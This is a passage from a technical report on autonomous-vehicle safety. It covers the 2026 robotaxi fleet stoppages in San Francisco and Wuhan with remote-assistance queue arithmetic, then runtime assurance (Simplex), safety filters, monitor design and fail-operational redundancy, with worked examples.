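A simple calculation shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. The calculation assumes 800 cars that each drive for 10 minutes before needing help, and 20 staff who each take 1 minute to answer a request. All of these numbers except the fleet size are invented.

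Each car drives for 10 minutes before it needs help, and receiving an answer takes 1 minute. If no car had to wait, each would ask for help every 11 minutes, and the 800 cars together would send about 73 requests a minute. The staff can clear at most 20 a minute, so answering every car once takes 40 minutes, and each car spends 29 of those minutes waiting.

If *N* cars each drive for *T* minutes between requests and *c* people each take *s* minutes to answer one, the average wait is *Ns*/*c* − *T* − *s* minutes, or zero if that is negative.

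| Staff on duty | Wait per request | Cars stationary at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 min | 600 |
| 40 | 9 min | 400 |
| 60 | 2.3 min | 200 |
| 73 | None | 73 |

The scenario in the last row requires slightly more people than the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet in February 2026. On an ordinary day, 20 people might look like too many. If each car needed help only once every 200 minutes, about four requests would arrive each minute and 16 of the 20 people would be idle.

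The queue also builds fast. If all 800 cars are driving when the power fails, about 250 are stopped after five minutes and 390 after ten.

Reducing the number of requests helps as much as adding staff. If each car drove for 40 minutes between requests, 20 people could just about keep up, although bursts of requests would still cause some waiting. Waymo took this approach after the outage, when it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

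The order in which staff answer the cars matters too. Smith, the legal scholar who proposed a minimum standard for stopping places, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. The second car in a line can't use an answer until the first car moves. If a quarter of the answers in the example went to cars that could not move and had to ask again, the staff would free only 15 cars a minute, and the cycle would lengthen from 40 minutes to 53.

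A car should therefore consider the length of the queue before it sends a request. If the expected wait is long, it should turn onto another road or park before it reaches the junction.

### How much of the gridlock was Waymo's fault?

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, because police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. But the 7,000 crossings include only successes. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of cars that blocked a lane, so its account doesn't show how much the cars added to the congestion.

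Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to struggle, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo gives a similar explanation. It says it introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

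People still disagree about whether Waymo should have prepared for this, and Koopman, who says it should have, has the better case. Power cuts are foreseeable in California, and a company that knows its staffing and how often its cars request help can work out in advance when a queue will form. His criticism that Waymo paused service too late is easier to make in hindsight, but when a queue grows by dozens of cars a minute, even a short delay adds many more cars to it.

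Smith also questions whether such cars qualify as Level 4. He argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that waits for help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. His argument is strongest for the cars that stopped inside junctions. It is weaker for those that waited at the stop line, at least for the first few seconds, because careful human drivers also hesitate at dark signals.

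### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The next mass stoppage left passengers stranded on fast roads. At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking traffic, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 taxis were involved, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

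One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The journey should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

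The police reported no injuries, but CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* mentions at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage. Lu's account also suggests that his car could still drive and had somewhere better to stop. If so, stopping in the traffic lane would count as a failure of the automated driving system (ADS) by Smith's minimum standard.

### What caused the Wuhan stoppage?

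The authorities have not published a cause. Police initially suspected a "system failure", a term that covers many possible faults. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars stopped together. The Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents a lost connection as fact but cites no source.

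Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. By July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still had not done so by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

A lost connection is the best available explanation, since it fits both the simultaneous stops and the message about the network. But a faulty server command or software update might have looked much the same to the passengers.

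If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, the network was a single point of failure for the whole fleet. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspect the "safe stop" did not allow for failures on this scale. A Level 4 car should be able to reach the roadside without a connection, because it must perform the fallback by itself.

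### How China responded

In April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety arrangements, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Regulators also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to other cities. Baidu had to suspend its Wuhan service, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

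The national review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed. By August, Apollo Go was carrying passengers again in some of Wuhan's outer districts, away from the busiest streets. A limited restart makes sense, but no cause has been published, so outsiders cannot check whether Baidu has fixed the problem or whether other fleets share it.

TechNode reports that China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, the June draft required a car to choose a reasonable response by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That requirement addresses the weakness suspected of causing the Wuhan stoppage.

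### Blocked ambulances and the Texas rules

A stopped robotaxi can delay an emergency crew by blocking its route, and it can also take up the crew's time if they have to move it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves. She said the responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" (quoted by Gioino). If each car takes a crew five minutes to move, 100 cars would take more than eight hours of crew time during an emergency.

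Even a single car can obstruct emergency services. That same month, a Waymo car blocked ambulances in Austin, Texas, during an active shooting, Gioino reports. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis had obstructed first responders, new Texas rules in June 2026 introduced licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

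Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This training helps a crew that meets one stalled car, but does little when hundreds stall across a city. A telephone line for emergency services also helps less in that situation if the same staff answer it and handle the backlog of stalled cars. A company should therefore reserve some staff for emergency calls and make sure they can prioritize a car that is blocking an ambulance.

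### Pausing a whole fleet

A company can also respond for its whole fleet, most simply by suspending the service. Stopping every car where it was would recreate the Wuhan stoppage. In San Francisco, Waymo instead had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The company told Fortune that most passengers had finished their trips by then. In the queue example, 20 people could clear all 800 cars in 40 minutes if each car parked after its next answer instead of driving on to another dark junction.

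A milder option is to withdraw the fleet from one type of road. Waymo did this in November 2026, after incidents in which its cars had been too willing to continue:

- Three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).
- On another freeway, a car tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that the police managed to hold it back.

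Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a fault in their shared software rather than one dirty sensor. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

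The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause was sensible, because a car in Phoenix running the same software could misread a closure the same way. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

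On 20 November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. The recall consists of a software update, so the cars stayed in service. The junction fault also matters for mass stoppages, because police are most likely to direct traffic by hand when a power cut has disabled the signals.

Shared software lets a company correct every car within days, but a bad update can spread just as widely. Updating a small group of cars first limits this risk but leaves the rest with the known fault for longer.

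### Recovery plans for fleets

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amending the UN rules on automated driving to include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The amendments would also divide responsibilities between the manufacturer, which designs the system, and the operator, which runs the service. This division would matter in a case like San Francisco's, where the design determined how often the cars requested help and the operator determined how many people could answer. Waymo did both jobs, but if they were split between two companies, each could blame the other.

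Smith and fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and cities that depend heavily on driverless vehicles. They want local officials to take part, since these officials often know the most about such problems but have little power over them.

A useful plan would set the point at which the operator must start parking cars. In the queue example, this is a sustained rate of more than 20 requests a minute, which the operator could detect within the first minute or two. The plan would also have to work without the mobile network, so each car would need a stored list of acceptable parking places and permission to use them without asking. Operators could test this by disconnecting a few empty cars at a quiet time and checking where they stop.

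## How does a system switch from an untrusted controller to a verified one?

A car that has lost contact with its operator must find a parking place by itself, perhaps using the same learned software that is in doubt. Runtime assurance (RTA) can avoid this problem by using a trusted monitor to check the untrusted function while it runs. The monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller, called the recovery function, before the vehicle becomes unsafe.

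The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the idea and called it Simplex. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proven correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program first. A small verified routine prevents that program from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less time than sorting it. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program fails.

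Driving is harder because no quick test can establish that a steering command is the right one. Simplex uses an easier test of whether the simple controller could still cope with the situation after the machine carried out the command. If it could, Simplex allows the command.

### From factory upgrades to an aviation standard

Simplex began as a way to update industrial software without shutting down the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused to install a proven improvement because the last change to the code had halted production. Redundant computers that vote on each output don't solve this problem. If engineers update one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the update has no effect. If they update two, any faulty outputs caused by a bug in the update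 outvote the correct one.

The Boeing 777 applies the same principle, according to Sha. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its backup is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" in a 2001 paper. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe in *ASTM F3269* how aviation later adopted it. A 2013 study for the US Air Force applied the term "run time assurance" to it, and in 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269-17, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. The second edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was still active in June 2026. It adds a method for determining where the protection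 applies, and it may also cover parts of crewed aircraft.

Aviation needed such a standard because the usual route to approval doesn't suit learned software. Developers normally trace every piece of code to a written requirement and show that it does nothing else. Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that they cannot do this for a learned component. With runtime assurance, they instead provide evidence about the parts around the network.

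### The five parts and their assurance levels

| Part | Task | Example in a car | Assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassured function (ASTM's "complex function") | Controls the system in normal operation | A learned driving model | No |
| Input manager | Rejects invalid data, checks that measurements are consistent, and passes trusted data on | Compares changes in lidar distance with wheel speed | Yes |
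| Safety monitor | Decides which function should be in control | Compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one function at a time | Disconnects the driving model from the brakes | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within safe limits, using only trusted data | A simple braking controller | Yes |

"Assured" means that developers have enough evidence of rigorous design. The amount needed depends on what could happen if the unassured function failed. Aviation grades software by assurance level, with level A the strictest. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a function would need level A, the parts that constrain it need level A too. The recovery function may perform less well than the function it replaces, but it must work safely wherever that function operates.

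This arrangement lets developers replace the learned function with less recertification, but ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, likewise keeps developers' existing duties for the monitored function in place. A poor function would also trigger the recovery function often, interrupting the trip each time.

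Many of the anomaly monitors in earlier sections are themselves learned models. Under the assurance rule, such a monitor cannot serve as the safety monitor unless developers can assure it. It can still give an early warning that makes the car slow down, as long as the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

The safety monitor uses two limits. The predefined bounds are the outer limit, and the whole arrangement has failed if the system crosses them. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds, and crossing it activates the recovery function. The system may then return to normal operation, continue safely under the recovery function, or fail because the recovery function cannot keep it within the bounds.

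The protection applies only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. In ASTM's notation, with *D*_M for the conditions that at least one monitor covers and *D*_RF for those that at least one recovery function covers, the protected conditions are:

*D*_RTA = *D*_RF ∩ *D*_M

If engineers have verified a car's braking controller up to 120 km/h but its monitor only up to 100 km/h, the car's guarantee holds only up to 100 km/h.

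A system with several recovery functions also needs an order of priority, because the functions can conflict. For example, a drone's ground-avoidance function might call for a turn that would take it outside its permitted area. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, handle such conflicts with an explicit ranking by consequence, which puts protecting people above saving the aircraft.

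### The recoverable set and the last moment to switch

A system that is breaking no safety rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can't stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule now, from a smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller will never break one.

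The safe set for the recovery function is called the recoverable set. The recovery function must therefore take control before the system leaves this set. The set's size depends on the controller, so a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

For a car at distance *d* from a stationary obstacle, with speed *v* and a recovery function that brakes at deceleration *b*, the recoverable set is all states where *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). Switching also takes time, which ASTM's 2017 edition divides into the time needed to process the inputs, to decide, and to start the recovery action. If these add up to *t*, the monitor must act while *d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*), which is the same stopping-distance rule that earlier limited speed to the trusted sight distance.

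At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres before it starts to brake. If it decelerates at 5 m/s², it needs another 40 metres to stop, so the switch must occur at least 46 metres from the obstacle. At 3 m/s², the braking distance is about 67 metres, so the switch must occur at least about 73 metres away.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the assumed braking rate and the other assumptions are correct. If engineers assume 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the car switches to the verified controller 46 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 46 km/h, even though every component has worked as designed.

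| Conditions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As designed (20 m/s, 0.3 s, 5 m/s²) | 46 m |
| The untrusted controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 50 m |
| The delay is 0.6 s | 52 m |
| The true speed is 22 m/s | 55 m |
| The brakes achieve only 3 m/s² | 73 m |

Worn or damaged brakes have the same effect as a wet road. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a Simplex design handles software faults well but may stop working after a physical failure, because the machine no longer behaves like the model the engineers used.

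Always assuming weak braking would be safer, but on a dry road the car would intervene 27 metres earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. Its system computes the recoverable set for the current conditions during operation, and can switch between several verified controllers. A car could similarly use 46 metres on a dry road and 73 on a wet one. The safety argument would then depend on the car's estimate of the road's grip, so that estimate would need the same assurance as the monitor.

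The standard also allows a human to be the recovery function, but the car must then hand over control early enough for the driver to take over and brake. Driving-simulator studies found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Using that time in the formula, and assuming the driver then brakes at 5 m/s², the car would have to hand over control 94 metres from the obstacle. With the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 allows, the distance would be 240 metres.

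### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Under Simplex, the untrusted controller has full control until the threshold, when the verified controller takes over completely. A safety filter works more gradually, letting safe commands through and changing unsafe ones only as much as necessary.

Many filters use a control barrier function *h*, a quantity that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

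d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The inequality limits how fast the system may approach the edge, and the limit tightens as the edge gets closer. At the edge, *h* may not decrease. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the one closest to the untrusted controller's request.

In the braking example, leaving out the delay, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If *a* is the car's acceleration, the inequality becomes:

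*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second and *b* = 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s faces these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | With the filter | With a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | May accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² | No limit |
| 80 m | May hold its speed | No limit |
| 60 m | Must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | No limit |
| 40 m | Must brake at 5 m/s² | Must brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter brakes earlier and more gently, which gives the traffic behind more time to react. A larger α makes the filter behave more like a switch. With α = 5 per second, the car could hold its speed until it was 44 metres from the obstacle.

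Hobbs and colleagues value filters for their smooth, minimal changes, but Jäger and colleagues criticise them for chattering, or changing rapidly back and forth. Tuning may explain part of this disagreement, since a filter that waits until the last few metres to intervene has to make sharper corrections. Switches can chatter too, and ASTM advises designers to prevent it.

Filters suit a controller that is usually right but occasionally too aggressive. They are less suited to anomalous inputs, because a command based on a meaningless image may not be worth preserving. In the example, the filter would still keep the car from hitting the obstacle, but would otherwise let it follow a plan with no sound basis. After a credible alarm about the camera, it makes more sense to switch to a controller that doesn't use the camera.

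### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), treats the pilot of a fighter aircraft as the unassured function. It predicts the aircraft's escape manoeuvres from measurements of its motion and compares them with the terrain ahead. It takes control only when a collision is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of the ground.

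In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the F-16 went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, flying nearby, told the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground. At the dive's average rate of descent, it would have hit the ground little more than three seconds later.

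According to Hook and Skoog, research on the system began in the mid-1980s. The US Air Force introduced it on its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and by about 2020 had credited it with saving nine lives. This is strong evidence that a late automatic switch can work outside the laboratory. But the count doesn't include needless activations, so it is little help in judging the harm from false alarms.

The pilot's loss of consciousness did not affect Auto GCAS's measurements of altitude, speed or terrain, so the recovery function still had good data to work with. A car with a doubtful camera may not have good data for its recovery function.

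### A neural network on the taxiway

Boeing's experimental taxiing system is closer to the case of the doubtful camera. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to guide an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer version that outputs the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. A network for the same task in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has more than two million adjustable parameters, too many for engineers to inspect one by one.

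Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance system around Boeing's platform. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the network:

- The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from satellite positioning.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted line. The system uses it when satellite positioning is unavailable or less accurate.
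- An inertial monitor adds up accelerations, and serves when neither of the others is available.

The system uses the best available estimate to predict how far from the line the aircraft would be after stopping. It then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

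To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rates for failures or needless stops, so these tests support the design but don't establish how safe it is.

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. In earlier sections, this kind of anomaly detector triggers the system's reaction, but Collins used it only to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing. The decision to slow or halt depended on the aircraft's position, which affects safety more directly than an unusual image does.

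### When a false input misleads every part

The architecture protects against a bad controller more reliably than against bad data. In the braking example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its monitor should trigger the switch when the obstacle is 46 metres away. If a fault adds 20 metres to every lidar distance, the obstacle is only 26 metres away when the reading reaches 46. The car covers 6 metres during the delay, brakes at 5 m/s² for the remaining 20, and hits the obstacle at about 51 km/h.

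No alarm sounds earlier, because the false readings are plausible. They lie within the sensor's normal range and fall by 20 metres each second, matching the wheel speed. The input manager accepts them, the monitor applies the correct formula to them, and the recovery function starts 20 metres too late. An attacker who can shift the readings by a constant amount could produce the same result.

The Collins design shows how such dependence can arise even between different monitors. The vision program and the network both rely on camera images, so glare could affect both. The system also uses the vision estimate to correct the satellite-based one, and starts the inertial monitor from whichever of those two is better. An error in the vision program could therefore spread to all three monitors. The inertial estimate needs correction, though, because an acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² would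 make it wrong by 18 metres after a minute.

### Independent sensors, input checks and monitoring of behaviour

Brat and Pai recommend that whatever disables the monitored function should not also disable the monitor. The most direct way to do this is to give the monitor its own sensors. If two sensors each give a dangerously wrong distance on one trip in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on one trip in 100 million. But if only 1% of those errors come from a cause that affects both sensors, such as heavy snow, both would be wrong on about one trip in a million, so the common cause matters far more than the quality of either sensor.

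When two sensors measure different distances, the monitor can conservatively use the shorter one, but this causes more false alarms. With more redundant channels, the system can settle some disagreements by vote, as airliners do.

A monitor can also use a simpler method to interpret its data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an obstacle detector that uses lidar and no machine learning. The detector is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever *y* ≥ *kx* + *c*, where *k* and *c* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The car's speed can then be limited so that it can stop within the guaranteed detection distance. With invented but plausible values of *k* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.2 metres, detection of an object 0.6 metres high would be guaranteed at 40 metres, and the car in the braking example could drive at up to 67 km/h.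 For a person lying on the road, perhaps 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed distance would be 10 metres and the limit 31 km/h.

Such limits make the car slow, and the original version of this architecture could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues relax this design in two ways. When a plan violates a limit, the safety layer sends that limit to the learned software so it can replan, and overrides it if the new plan is also unsafe. The safety layer may also use some learned outputs, such as the position of the lane, although certification standards normally forbid this. Their proof holds only under certain conditions on how faults can spread from one function to another.

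Both changes have drawbacks. The extra attempt takes time, and at 20 m/s every tenth of a second adds 2 metres to the distance at which the switch must occur. Bansal and colleagues also define independence narrowly, classing lane detection and obstacle detection as independent if neither uses the other's output, even when both use the same sensor. This separation prevents a software fault in one from spreading to the other, but mud on a shared lens could still degrade both.

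Input checks are cheaper than extra sensors. They catch impossible values, corrupted messages, sudden jumps and measurements that contradict the laws of motion. Comparing lidar distance with wheel speed cannot catch the constant 20-metre error, because that comparison tests only changes in distance. A second source of absolute distance, such as radar, would reveal the error, so what input checks can catch depends on the independent data available.

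The remaining option is to monitor what the vehicle does instead of what it perceives, as the wheel-slip check did in the Cruise crash. A behaviour monitor can detect dangers that no one linked to a particular sensor in advance, but it often reacts late because the behaviour must first become abnormal. For example, it would not intervene if a car were driving smoothly along its lane towards an obstacle the car hadn't detected.

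A designer can also reduce the number of inputs that the recovery function needs. Once a car has started braking to a stop in a straight line, a false camera image or lidar distance cannot affect the manoeuvre, though it could misdirect a car that is steering to the shoulder. The motorway car could therefore have both functions and use the shoulder stop only while independent sensors agree about the lane and the traffic. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the straight-line stop, so its recovery function must rely on some sensors until it lands.

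## What if stopping is not safe?

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. Road vehicles can stop, but not always safely. A lorry deep inside a tunnel should drive out if it can, and a car that loses its steering at motorway speed needs another way to steer while it brakes. In these situations the machine has no immediate safe state, so after a fault it must keep working until it reaches one. Designers have to specify how long any backup system must last and what it must be able to do.

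| Example | Safe state | Time to reach it | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 100 km/h with a steering fault | Stationary in its lane or on the shoulder | 7 to 14 s | Steering, brakes, lane detection |
| Lorry in a tunnel, 3 km from the exit, at 50 km/h | Parked outside | 3.6 min | The same, plus the engine |
| Aircraft at 23,000 feet (7,000 m), descending at 1,500 feet a minute | Stationary on a runway | At least 15 min | Flight controls, navigation, landing gear, usually engines |

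### How long must the backup last?

The car-industry standard ISO 26262 separates the time available to react to a fault from the time the vehicle then spends getting to safety. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the first, called the fault tolerant time interval, as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. If a car's steering fails at 100 km/h while the car is pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane, the car drifts sideways at about 0.48 metres a second. With 0.8 metres between the car and the lane line, it crosses the line after about 1.65 seconds, so the backup must be steering before then.

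Emergency operation begins once the vehicle has reacted to the fault and ends when it reaches a safe state, and the length of that period is the emergency operation time interval. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) also covers the emergency operation tolerant time interval, which is the longest it can last before the risk becomes unreasonable. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives 10 seconds as an example of how long a car should keep its core functions. That is enough for the 7-second stop in lane, but not for the 14-second stop on the shoulder.

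A short interval also limits the risk of a second fault. If the remaining channel fails once every 10,000 hours on average, its chance of failing is about one in 2.6 million during a 14-second stop and one in 40,000 during a 15-minute descent.

These intervals are harder to apply to an anomalous input, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. When a working camera records something strange, there is no fault from which to measure the interval, and the danger may begin before the alarm. Even for ordinary faults, engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*.

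### What happens after the first fault?

Three architectures are common. The table assumes that the system detects each fault and that the faults are independent.

| Architecture | After the first fault | After a second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-checking pairs | The faulty pair shuts down and the other takes over | The second pair shuts down too, and nothing replaces it |
| Two-out-of-three voting | The two healthy channels outvote the faulty one | The remaining channels may disagree, with no majority to settle it |
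| Main channel with a simpler fallback | The fallback takes over with reduced performance | Nothing replaces the fallback |

In a self-checking pair, two processors do the same calculation and another component compares the results. A disagreement reveals a fault but not which processor is wrong, so the whole pair has to shut down. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) describes a version with two pairs in separate control units. After one pair fails, and until it is repaired, the system is only fail-safe, which is a problem for a vehicle that cannot reach a safe state.

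Voting among three channels masks the first fault without interruption, but the voter becomes a single point of failure. Ghadhab and colleagues therefore require the voter to meet level D, the strictest of the car industry's four safety integrity levels, while each channel needs only level B.

A fallback channel can be simpler than the main one, as in the monitor-and-switch designs already described. In one of Ghadhab and colleagues' designs, the main channel detects its own hardware faults and signals a switch to activate the fallback. Keeping the fallback off until then reduces wear, but its start-up time uses part of the fault tolerant time interval.

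Many engineers call all of these architectures fail-operational. Under the definitions of Stolte and colleagues, a car whose fallback offers reduced performance is fail-degraded.

Real systems combine the patterns. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) outlines the architecture of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A main channel that uses all the sensors plans a comfortable drive. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that an industry working group that compared published architectures in 2023 also favoured designs with a main channel, a checker and a fallback.

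### Redundancy in a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi has nobody to press the brake pedal, so it needs backups for more than its sensors. Waymo's safety reports describe backup braking and steering, independent power supplies for critical systems, and a second computer that can stop the car. These backups depend on one another, since a second steering motor is useless if it shares a failed power supply with the first, and a second computer cannot stop the car without working brakes.

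*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) reviewed safety reports from Waymo and General Motors and found that both companies duplicated all critical subsystems. The reports gave little detail about how the cars resolve disagreements between duplicates. Resolving them matters most after an anomalous input, when both duplicates may be working and still produce different results.

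Ghadhab and colleagues used invented failure rates to model how much the physical layout affects reliability. The system failed about once in a million hours when the normal path and the safety path ran on separate hardware. When both ran on one computing platform, it failed six times as often, and the safety path was never able to take over.

Even the better layout was far from level D, which allows at most one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. One reason is that the modelled car needed all four of its actuators, such as the brakes, to work. If each actuator fails once in 10 million hours, the four together produce 40 failures in 100 million hours, which is 40 times the limit, no matter how many computers the car has.

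### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours, so its probability of failing in any given hour is 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power surge. The probability becomes:

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

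The common cause makes a double failure 500 times as likely. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 10 hours a day, a double failure would happen every 20 days, compared with about once in 27 years if the channels were independent.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A share of 1% would give about 10⁻⁶, a fifth as much, but even a share of 0.01% would double the figure for independent failures. If engineers halve each channel's failure rate, independent double failures fall to a quarter, but common-cause failures fall only by half. At this point, separating the power supplies, wiring and software is a better use of effort than making the parts more reliable.

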